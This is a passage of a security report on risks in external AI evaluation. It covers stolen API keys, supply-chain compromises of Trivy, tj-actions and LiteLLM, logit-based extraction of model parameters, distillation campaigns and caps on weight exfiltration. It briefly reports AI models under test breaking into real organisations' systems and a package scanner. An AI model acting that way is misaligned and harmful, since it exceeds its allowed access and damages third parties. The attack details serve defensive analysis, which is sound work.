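The group could query Mythos, which was a serious loss even without the weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Ordinary subscriptions don't include Mythos, so a login for it was worth much more to a criminal than METR's stolen key. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if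 a random online forum could get in, China already had, but he gave no other evidence.

### LLaMA and the loss of weights

The 2023 leak of LLaMA was worse in one respect, because Meta had given approved researchers the weights themselves. The leak happened about a week after Meta announced the model. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

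Anthropic could cut off access to Mythos by closing an account, and Braintrust's customers could revoke their keys. But Meta could only object when others shared the files, and each new copy worked without further contact with the company.

Developers rarely send evaluators a copy of the weights. The LLaMA case illustrates what could happen if they did, but it is a poor guide to the risk of ordinary remote testing.

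### Many holders and shared vendors

Giving access to more organisations raises the chance that at least one of them will have a breach. Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of a breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. The probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten organizations have access to a model and each independently has a 3% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. With 40 organizations, roughly the number of companies that had access to Mythos, it would be about 70%. Nobody has published a reliable breach rate for evaluators, so the 3% is only an example.

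If ten companies instead store their keys with one vendor, and the vendor also has a 3% chance of a breach, the chance that thieves take any keys falls to 3%. But a breach then exposes all ten companies at once. The average number of companies exposed per year is 0.3 in both cases, since 10 × 0.03 equals 1 × 0.03 × 10. In practice, companies usually keep their own copies as well, so the vendor is an additional place from which a thief can steal the key:

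| Who holds the keys | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Companies exposed by one breach | Average number of companies exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten companies holds its own | 26% | 1 | 0.3 |
| One vendor holds all ten | 3% | 10 | 0.3 |
| The companies and the vendor both hold copies | 28% | 1 or 10 | 0.6 |

Whether a shared vendor is safer depends on whether the keys give access to one model or several. If ten evaluators have keys to the same unreleased model, a thief needs to steal only one. If all ten worked through a single well-protected system instead, the developer's risk would fall from 26% to 3%. But if ten developers each give the same evaluator a key to a different model, one breach could expose all ten models.

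These calculations assume that a shared vendor is as hard to break into as each of its clients. It might be harder to break into because it can afford more security staff, or it might attract more determined thieves because it has more to steal. The companies' risks may not be independent either, because many of them use the same software. If ten companies each have a 3% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach can be anywhere from 3%, if they are all breached together, to 30%, if no two are ever breached in the same year. A vendor's errors can also cause harm without a thief. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from third-party test environments.

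### What narrower and shorter-lived keys would change

Developers can limit the damage from a breach by restricting what a key can do (its scope) and by making it expire. Expiry would have helped most at LiteLLM, whose software many AI developers use. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company accidentally published a key in May 2026 and removed the file containing it, but did not revoke the key. An attacker used the key in October to begin an attack on LiteLLM's users. A 30-day expiry would have made it useless by then. An expiry date on the inactive user's key at Comet might have kept that intruder out too.

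At METR, the thief's usage averaged about $29,000 a day. A key that expired after a day would have cut the loss to roughly that amount, but only if the thief could not get the next key. The thief had also set up lasting access to the researcher's server, so if that server had renewed its key automatically, the thief could have taken each new one. Even then, a spending limit of $1,000 a day would have capped the loss at $21,000 over the three weeks, but only the developer could have offered one. METR has since shortened the life of its credentials, narrowed various permissions and added spending alerts where it can.

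Braintrust's case is harder because a platform that runs tests every day needs working keys every day. If it stored a permanent secret for obtaining new keys, a thief would take that instead. Customers could issue a separate key for each test and let it expire when the test ended. If ten customers each ran tests for two hours a day, at times spread evenly over the day, a thief who copied the stored keys once would find fewer than one working key on average (10 × 2/24, or about 0.8). A thief who stayed in the system for a full day could still collect all ten. Restricting each key to one model, with no access to the customer's files, would help in that case too.

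Expiring logins would have made little difference for Mythos if the contractor still worked for the vendor, because the system would have kept renewing the login. Limiting the account to the models the contractor needed for the job could have blocked the group, unless the job required Mythos. In that case, Anthropic or the vendor would have needed other controls, such as accepting logins only from approved devices, as METR does for most of its services, and watching for unusual use.

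Ending access promptly also reduces the chance of a loss. If each holder has access for a fraction t of the year and the risk is constant over time, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). Ten evaluators with four weeks of access each would have a combined risk of about 2.3%, compared with 26% for a full year. This works only if the evaluators keep no valuable material, such as transcripts or weights, after their accounts close.

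## When a scanner or build action is compromised

Attackers can also steal an evaluator's keys through the tools in its build system. Third parties write most of these tools, and an attacker who takes over one can collect credentials from everyone who runs it. Attackers did this in March 2025 with a build action that lists changed files, and again in March 2026 with a security scanner.

### Why scanners attract attackers

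Teams usually set a scanner to run automatically, for instance after every code change, so most of the time nobody is watching it. The scanner has to read widely, because a flaw or a forgotten password could be in any file. It also often shares a machine with credentials. A typical workflow might build, scan and publish a program on one machine that holds the publishing key from the start.

On GitHub, permissions apply to a whole workflow or to a job, which is a group of steps that run on the same machine. *Granite* (2025) points out that every step can therefore use permissions that only other steps need. In the paper's example, an action that only has to list changed files could also approve a proposed change to the code. The paper proposes enforcing permissions separately for each step.

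Scanners are most common in organisations that take security seriously, so an attacker who controls one may reach victims that are otherwise hard to break into. The attacker can also be an AI model under test, and one such model has broken into a package scanner.

### Version labels and exact commits

People who write workflows have to specify which version of each action to run, and most use a version label, such as 0.34.0. The label points to a commit, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can usually move it to a different one. Suppose an evaluator's workflow specifies version 0.34.0, which points to commit A on Wednesday, and an attacker moves the label to commit B on Thursday. The next time the workflow runs, it downloads B, although nobody at the evaluator has changed anything or received a warning.

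The evaluator can prevent this by naming the exact commit. Each commit has an identifier, which is a digest of the code and its history. A workflow that specifies this identifier will either get that commit or fail. Programmers call this pinning, and GitHub advises pinning every third-party action to a full commit identifier.

Like any digest, a pin doesn't help if the code was already malicious when the evaluator pinned it. It also doesn't cover anything else the action downloads when it runs, which mattered in the attack on Trivy.

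### The tj-actions attack of March 2025

The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files a programmer has changed, so later steps can check only those. According to GitHub's *tj-actions changed-files through 45.0.7 allows remote attackers to discover secrets* (2025), over 23,000 repositories used it. On 14 and 15 March 2025, its version labels pointed to a malicious commit. OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the affected labels as v1 to v45.0.7, so choosing an old, trusted version gave no protection.

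The malicious code copied secrets from the build machine into the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The secrets included access keys, npm tokens and private cryptographic keys, according to *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring software flagged an unexpected connection from a build machine to an outside address.

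The attackers had reached tj-actions through other code-checking tools. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues) traces the attack to November 2024 and a workflow belonging to SpotBugs, which looks for bugs in code. From SpotBugs the attackers got into reviewdog, a code review tool. One of tj-actions' workflows ran reviewdog's action on a machine that held a token with write access, and the attackers took the token. They first went after the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but failed to use any secrets or publish any packages there.

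The number of repositories that leaked secrets was much lower than 23,000. The security company Endor Labs confirmed leaks in only 218, according to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives the intermediate steps in that count, and GitGuardian made a separate one:

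| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that referred to the action | 5,416 | About 14,000 |
| Ran it during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Affected | 218 repositories leaked secrets | 276 runs showed signs of the attack |

Most repositories were unaffected because none of their workflows ran during the attack. Of the 614 that did run, some were protected because they had pinned the action to an exact commit, and others because they ran before the attackers moved the labels. GitGuardian found that about 30% of recent changes to workflows using the action pinned it to a commit.

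Most of the leaked secrets were also of little use to a thief. GitGuardian counted 603, of which 466 were temporary tokens that GitHub creates for each run and cancels soon afterwards. The other 137 included Amazon keys and personal GitHub tokens, which can last much longer. Only 1% of the 603 secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

The number of leaks may be somewhat higher, because owners deleted the logs of 256 runs before GitGuardian could read them, and neither company could have read the logs of other people's private repositories. Still, 23,000 is the number of repositories that used the action, and only about one in a hundred of them are known to have leaked anything. An evaluator whose workflow ran in those two days could have been worse off than most, because a key for testing a model usually has to stay valid for the whole evaluation.

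### The Trivy attack of March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in code and container images. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the attackers could still use.

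*Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory by Trivy's maintainers, explains how the clean-up may have failed. Aqua replaced the credentials over a few days instead of revoking them all at once. The attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as Aqua created them.

On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's scanning action to code that stole credentials. They also moved all seven labels on a second action, which installs Trivy, and published a malicious version of the scanner itself. The malicious scanning action ran the real scan after stealing credentials, so users got the results they expected. The malicious scanner was available for about three hours, the installing action for about four and the scanning action for about twelve.

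Aqua removed the malicious code and brought in outside investigators, but the attackers returned on 22 March. They made some of Aqua's internal repositories public and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, which stayed up for about ten hours. Aqua has found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which use a separate build system and adopt changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

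Pinning protected most users who did it, but not necessarily those who had pinned Trivy's scanning action to a commit from before April 2025. Until then, the scanning action used a version label to fetch the installing action, so the pinned code was safe but could download the malicious installer. Users could have avoided this only by checking what the pinned action downloaded or by updating the pin.

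The attackers redirected every label on the scanning action except 0.35.0. The maintainers say this label was protected because they had published it with GitHub's immutable releases feature, which stops anyone from moving a label after publication. Aqua gives the same reason on its blog, but also suggests that the attackers left the label alone because it already pointed to the newest code, on which they had based their own version. Aqua found that GitHub's website had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected labels too, perhaps because the attackers turned the feature on after moving them, so a user who relied on the badge would have trusted a malicious version.

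### From LiteLLM to Mercor

LiteLLM is a software library that lets a program send requests to many AI companies' models in the same format. Its build system used Trivy for security scans. On 24 March, five days after the main attack on Trivy, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, was the first to report the problem to PyPI, which blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

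In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identify three weaknesses in their build system: all the steps shared one environment, that environment always held the keys for publishing releases, and the scan did not pin the version of Trivy it used. They believe a malicious version of Trivy ran during a scan and stole the keys. Pinning Trivy to a safe version would have kept the malicious code out, and running the scan in a separate environment without the keys would have protected them even if that code ran.

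The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who reviewed that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM has since begun signing its releases, but this helps only users who check the signatures.

The link to Trivy is likely but not fully confirmed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes Trivy was the source, and also that the attackers may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. LiteLLM hired Google's Mandiant team to confirm the source. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) attributes the compromise to Trivy without qualification, and MITRE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), the official vulnerability record, lists both LiteLLM releases as affected software. These records may rely on what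 LiteLLM said, in which case they add no independent evidence.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, used LiteLLM. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor confirmed a security incident in early April and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

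The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had stolen Mercor's data and released a sample, which allegedly included Slack messages. But according to SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, nobody knew how Lapsus$ had obtained the data. Another group, TeamPCP, is the main suspect in the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. Its name appears in the malicious code, although Aqua warns that somebody else could have put it there.

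If the LiteLLM attack did lead to the theft, the consequences may have reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the people who guessed the model's web address had used information that hackers took from Mercor. The chain from the scanner to the model would then have five links, with very different levels of support:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The February theft let attackers back into Trivy | Aqua Security confirmed it |
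| Trivy exposed LiteLLM's publishing keys | LiteLLM believes so |
| The malicious LiteLLM releases affected Mercor | Mercor confirmed it |
| Lapsus$ obtained Mercor's data as a result | Lapsus$ claims to have the data, but its route is unknown |
| Information from Mercor helped outsiders reach Mythos | Press reports, which Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed |

Mercor's customers acted before every step of the attack had been proved. Meta paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed, according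 to Fortune.

There seems to be no public count of LiteLLM's victims as careful as the two for tj-actions. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an OECD website, puts the number at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It doesn't separate those that installed a malicious version from those that lost a secret, and in the tj-actions case the difference between those two numbers was very large.

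### Evaluation software that uses LiteLLM

A library like LiteLLM is useful to evaluators because they often run the same test on several companies' models. Two public projects have called models through it: τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, and SWE-agent, which researchers use to test how well models fix software. Evaluators could also have installed LiteLLM without choosing to, since its maintainers warned that other packages, including AI agent frameworks, might have downloaded it automatically. They did not name any evaluation frameworks. No evaluator appears to have reported losing a key in this attack.

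Using such a framework was not enough to expose an evaluator. The malicious versions reached only those who installed LiteLLM during the attack without specifying a safe version. The risk therefore depended on how often an evaluator installed it. If malicious code is available for a fraction d of a day, and a system makes k fresh installations at random times that day, the chance that at least one is malicious is

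1 − (1 − d)^k.

For LiteLLM, d was about 40/1,440, or 1/36. An evaluator who made one fresh installation that day had a risk of about 3%, while one whose tests built 100 new containers, each downloading the latest version, would have had a risk of about 94%. Evaluators could avoid this by building a container once and reusing it, or by pinning the versions of everything inside it. LiteLLM's official container was safe because it pinned its versions.

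### How common the weaknesses are

Koishybayev and colleagues studied 447,238 GitHub workflows in 2022. According to *Beyond the YAML File* (2026), they found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed and that 23.7% could let an outsider run code by proposing a change. In 2023, Muralee and colleagues used a tool called ARGUS to trace how text from outsiders moved through about 2.8 million workflows, and found serious flaws in 4,307 of them, or about 0.16%. The 23.7% had a potentially dangerous setting, whereas ARGUS looked for a specific path by which an attacker could insert commands.

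The figure for permissions is probably out of date. GitGuardian wrote in 2025 that GitHub's temporary tokens are very restrictive unless somebody changes the settings. But *Granite* describes a workflow that sets no permissions and so gets its repository's defaults, which can still include write access to almost everything. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) sampled 382 workflows and found that 71.2% set no permissions of their own.

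The same study found that only 6.3% of workflows pinned even one action to an exact commit. For Python projects, the figure was 2.7%. The Python sample is small (222 workflows), but much of the software for testing AI models is written in Python.

Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that 71% of organisations never pinned an action and only 4% pinned all the actions they took from GitHub's public marketplace. These rates look better than the figure of 6.3% of workflows partly because an organisation with many workflows has to pin only one action to be left out of the 71%. Datadog sells monitoring and security software, and its figures come from organisations that use its products, which may be more careful than average. Even so, 2% of them were running an unpinned action that attackers had previously compromised.

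Datadog Security Labs (2026) also reports that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that outsiders could start or influence in dangerous ways. In a much larger academic study, *Action Required*, Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026) examined 338,812 public repositories and surveyed more than 100 developers. They found that few projects followed GitHub's security advice.

LiteLLM's other weakness, the permanent publishing key, is also common. According to a summary on daily.dev, a scan of 152,000 repositories behind Python packages found 44,000 that still stored such keys. GitHub recommends replacing them with trusted publishing, in which the workflow proves its identity to the package site and receives permission to publish, so the project has no permanent key to steal.

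None of these studies sampled evaluators. A developer could check an evaluator's public workflows for pins and permissions in a few minutes, but private workflows are harder to check and may be the ones that use the model keys.

### Keeping scans away from secrets

Giving up scanning because of the Trivy compromise would be a mistake. Datadog found that 87% of organisations were running software with at least one exploitable vulnerability, and a scanner can find many of these before an attacker does. GitHub scans every package published on npm and finds malicious code in hundreds of new ones each day. Nobody seems to have compared how many break-ins scanners prevent with how many they cause, but the benefits are clearly large.

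Scanners can also find the weaknesses that made these attacks possible. After the attack, LiteLLM added zizmor, which checks workflows for unpinned actions and leaked credentials. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes a test of zizmor on 41,253 workflows from 6,612 popular repositories. The test led to 20 bug reports, and zizmor failed on some valid workflows, so a team can't assume it has checked everything.

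But a scanner can do most of this without a publishing key or a key to an AI model. By 30 March, LiteLLM was publishing releases from a new build system with isolated environments. A workflow could build the software on one machine and scan a copy on another that has no secrets. A third machine would publish the software only if the scan found no serious problems and the file's digest matched that of the scanned copy. Trusted publishing still needs this separation, because if the scan and the release were steps in the same GitHub job, a malicious scanner could use the job's permission to publish.

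Separation adds the time needed to move files between machines and gives the team more to set up and maintain. Some scans also need credentials of their own, for example to download a private container image or to test whether a leaked key still works. The team can give the scanner a key that only reads the image, but the team would then have to test leaked keys elsewhere or not at all.

A malicious scanner without access to secrets could still copy the code it read or report that dangerous software was safe. Copying is a risk for evaluators because their private code may contain unpublished test questions, which would be worthless if a developer trained a model on them. Evaluators could download the scanner's list of known vulnerabilities first, then block its internet access while it reads the code. This would have prevented Trivy's malicious code from sending anything out during the scan.

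Separation is less useful for software like LiteLLM, which can't query a model without a key. An evaluator using such software has to rely more on pinning versions and waiting before installing new ones. Half of the organisations in Datadog's study had used a library within a day of its release, and Datadog estimates that waiting a week could stop most malicious packages. A week's wait would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Waiting would not have helped users of Trivy's actions who relied on version labels, because the attackers changed versions that were already months or years old.

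Waiting to install new versions also delays security fixes. Datadog found an average of 1.3 known vulnerabilities in libraries published in 2025, compared with 3.8 in those from 2023, so an evaluator that pins its software and never updates it will gradually become easier to attack. It could install urgent security fixes at once and wait a week for everything else. Waiting works partly because other people install new versions first and notice when something is wrong, as FutureSearch did with LiteLLM.

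Evaluators can also limit how many keys a malicious library could reach. If an evaluator tests models from four companies on one machine, a compromised copy of LiteLLM could steal all four keys. Using a separate machine for each company, with only that company's key on it, would limit the loss from one infected machine to one key. But all four keys would still be stolen if every machine installed the malicious version on the same day, so the evaluator would also need to stagger their updates.

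## What query access and internal access reveal about a model

A thief who steals an evaluator's key can query a model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The thief may still learn something about the weights from the model's answers, or collect enough answers to train another model to imitate it. People call both of these "model theft", and they use the same phrase for copying the weights. The three outcomes need different access and cause very different losses:

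| Outcome | What the thief gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial parameter recovery | Some facts about the model's design, and perhaps one layer | Queries that reveal the scores of possible next tokens |
| Distillation | A new model that imitates the original | A large number of ordinary answers, though raw reasoning helps |
| Copying the weights | The model itself | A way into the machines that hold the weights, or a copy from someone who has one |

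### Recovering part of a model from its outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the first extraction of exact parameters from a commercial language model through its public API. The attack used a mathematical property of the model's last layer.

The earlier layers of a language model turn a prompt into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector, h. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, to give a logit for each token in the vocabulary:

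z = Wh.

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden vector. The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden dimension d of only 8,192. The 32,000 logits therefore depend on 8,192 numbers and can't vary independently.

A model's logits can reveal its width, which is the number of entries, d, in its hidden vector. In a tiny model with three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b, the logits might be a, b and a + b. The third is always the sum of the first two, so every possible set of logits lies on a plane in three-dimensional space. Anyone who saw enough sets would notice the plane and conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers. In a real model, the logits likewise vary in at most d independent directions, and counting those directions reveals d.

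The logits also reveal the last layer, but only up to a transformation. If G is any invertible d × d matrix, then

z = Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h),

so W and WG can produce exactly the same logits. Knowing how the model rescales its hidden vectors narrows the possibilities without settling on one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends this mathematics to look for information about the layer beneath.

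Carlini and colleagues first tested the idea on six models whose weights were public. They found the width to within one in five cases. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
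|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

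The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights, it would have 32,000 × 8,192, or about 262 million (0.4%). In the 7-billion-parameter version, the share would be about 1.9%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered and no obvious way to recover the layers below it. The model's width is more interesting to a competitor, because it often indicates the model's total size, which many developers keep secret.

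The attack relied on an API option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and it was about ten times cheaper when the API also returned log-probabilities. The researchers suggested removing the option, refusing requests that combined it with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the scores, though each defence makes the API less useful to legitimate users. After the researchers warned them, Google and OpenAI changed their APIs, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive.

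A developer that gives evaluators log-probabilities partly reverses those restrictions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's width, but add that log-probabilities make test results less noisy. Complete logits would make the width much easier to find. Carlini and colleagues needed just over 2,048 complete sets of logits to find the width of Pythia-1.4B, an open model. OpenAI's babbage has the same width, but finding it through the public API took up to 4 million queries.

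Many tests need only a few scores. A multiple-choice test, for example, may need only the log-probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. If the API only ever returns those four, the scores can vary in at most four directions, however many questions the evaluator asks, so the evaluator can't use them to work out a width in the thousands.

Evaluators who can run software on the developer's machines may learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues, who showed that an attacker on the same server as a language model could find the width of every hidden layer. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that an attacker could also use gradients to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. Such methods have not worked on large language models, which have many more layers and more complicated parts.

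### Distillation campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but most forbid customers from using it to build a competing model.

OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek became public in 2025, but Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is a request and its reply). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

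| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
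| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The other two companies in the September report were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which seems to have collected them by secretly running a service that resold access to American models.

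These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Its figures for Alibaba have also changed. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, from more than 25,000 accounts. The September total is about five times as large for a period twice as long, so either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later linked more of the traffic to Alibaba.

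*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, an expert who says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's AI development. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The US government supports Anthropic's general account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and says they have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Compared with Anthropic's list, it leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime but adds StepFun, which suggests the agencies didn't simply copy Anthropic's findings, although they may have used data from American developers.

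### How evaluation compares in volume

Evaluators don't appear to publish how many requests they send, so any comparison depends on assumptions. A hypothetical evaluation with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and 75 requests per attempt would produce 150,000 exchanges. That is about as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, but a thousandth of the number it attributes to Alibaba. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. Even if it had sent a million requests to each, the total would be only a fifth of what Anthropic says Alibaba sent in three months.

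In their normal work, evaluators are therefore unlikely to match the largest distillation campaigns, but a thief with an evaluator's key might come closer. The key stolen from METR in March 2026 allowed about $600,000 of use in three weeks. At an assumed price of five cents per exchange, that would pay for 12 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. Distillers create thousands of accounts partly because developers keep banning them, but evaluators may need unusually high rate limits on a single account. Charnock and colleagues warn that ordinary limits can leave an evaluator with too little data for statistically significant results.

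Evaluation can also look like distillation. Anthropic says the signs of a distillation campaign are a very large number of requests about a few subjects, repetitive prompts, and a focus on the abilities most useful for training a model. Many tests of coding or reasoning would fit this description.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller and did this, the evaluator could report that the model was less capable than it really was. The developer could exempt evaluators' accounts from this defence, but anyone who stole an evaluator's key would then be exempt too. It would be safer to exempt only requests from the evaluator's own machines, up to an agreed volume.

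### What raw reasoning and log-probabilities add

Some exchanges contain much more useful training material than others, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and include the model's mistakes and corrections. A model trained on it can therefore learn the method as well as the answer.

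Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, partly to make transcripts less useful to distillers. It says several of the Chinese companies tried hard to get the full reasoning. One sent more than 12,000 trial requests, most of which failed, and then used what had worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic's research found that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. A distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards, and the research found that it could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

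Some evaluators receive the model's full reasoning, as METR did for its industry-wide report. If an evaluator keeps these transcripts, a thief could copy them without sending any requests to the model, so the developer's systems for detecting distillation would miss the theft. The transcripts would be less varied than the data from a large distillation campaign, but they might include a lot of coding and long, multi-step tasks, which the distillers particularly wanted.

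Transcripts are already being bought and sold. Uren describes resellers who offer Chinese customers access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price and recover part of the difference by selling records of the customers' exchanges. Anthropic says the transcripts SenseTime bought came from intermediaries such as third-party apps and routing services, which pass requests on to models. An evaluator that used a service like this could have its transcripts sold even if nobody broke into its systems.

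Log-probabilities help a distiller in another way. An ordinary answer shows only which token the model produced, while log-probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. A distiller without them could ask the same question many times and count the results. Estimating a probability p with a standard error of s takes

n = p(1 − p) / s²

answers. For a token with a probability of 60% and a standard error of one percentage point, n is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01², or 2,400. A single response with log-probabilities gives the exact figure. But the campaigns that Anthropic described collected text, so distillers can manage without log-probabilities, and most of them would probably choose raw reasoning if they could have only one of the two.

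### Copying the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities without having to train one, and can also train away its safeguards. No known method can reconstruct a large model's full weights from its answers, so the thief has to reach a machine that holds them or get them from someone who has a copy.

The best-known study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. According to a summary by the evaluation company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, it identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. It then defines five levels of security to match.

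The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, a law firm's summary, lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials first. Attackers used both methods against evaluators and their suppliers in 2026. A malicious scanner apparently stole LiteLLM's publishing keys, and a thief took METR's API key. Neither incident exposed a model's weights, because the keys didn't give access to the machines that stored the weights. If an evaluator's account could read the weights, an attacker who stole its credentials could take the whole model.

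RAND's main advice is therefore to restrict who and what can reach the weights. SecurityWeek reports that the study also calls for extra protection against anyone copying them out. One way to provide that protection is to limit how much data can leave the machines where the weights are, since weights take up far more space than text. If a model has N parameters of b bytes each, and the developer lets C bytes leave per day, copying the whole model takes at least

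N × b / C

days. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, or 1,000 GB, so a daily cap of 10 GB would stretch the theft to 100 days. An evaluation of 20 business days lasts about four weeks, during which at most 280 GB could leave, or 28% of the model. Smaller models are harder to protect in this way. The largest LLaMA model, at 130 GB, would take only 13 days. Compression also helps the thief, and storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the 100 days to 50.

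The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in time and the cap covers every route out of the system, including backups, software updates and employees' connections.

A 10 GB daily cap would be too low for a popular public service. If an average reply takes up 4 KB, about 1,000 tokens, the Alibaba campaign alone would have used 12 GB on its busiest day. An evaluation needs much less, since the hypothetical test with 150,000 exchanges would produce about 0.6 GB of replies in total. A developer could therefore run a separate copy of the model for evaluators and let only 1 GB of data leave it each day. At that rate, copying the trillion-parameter model would take almost three years.

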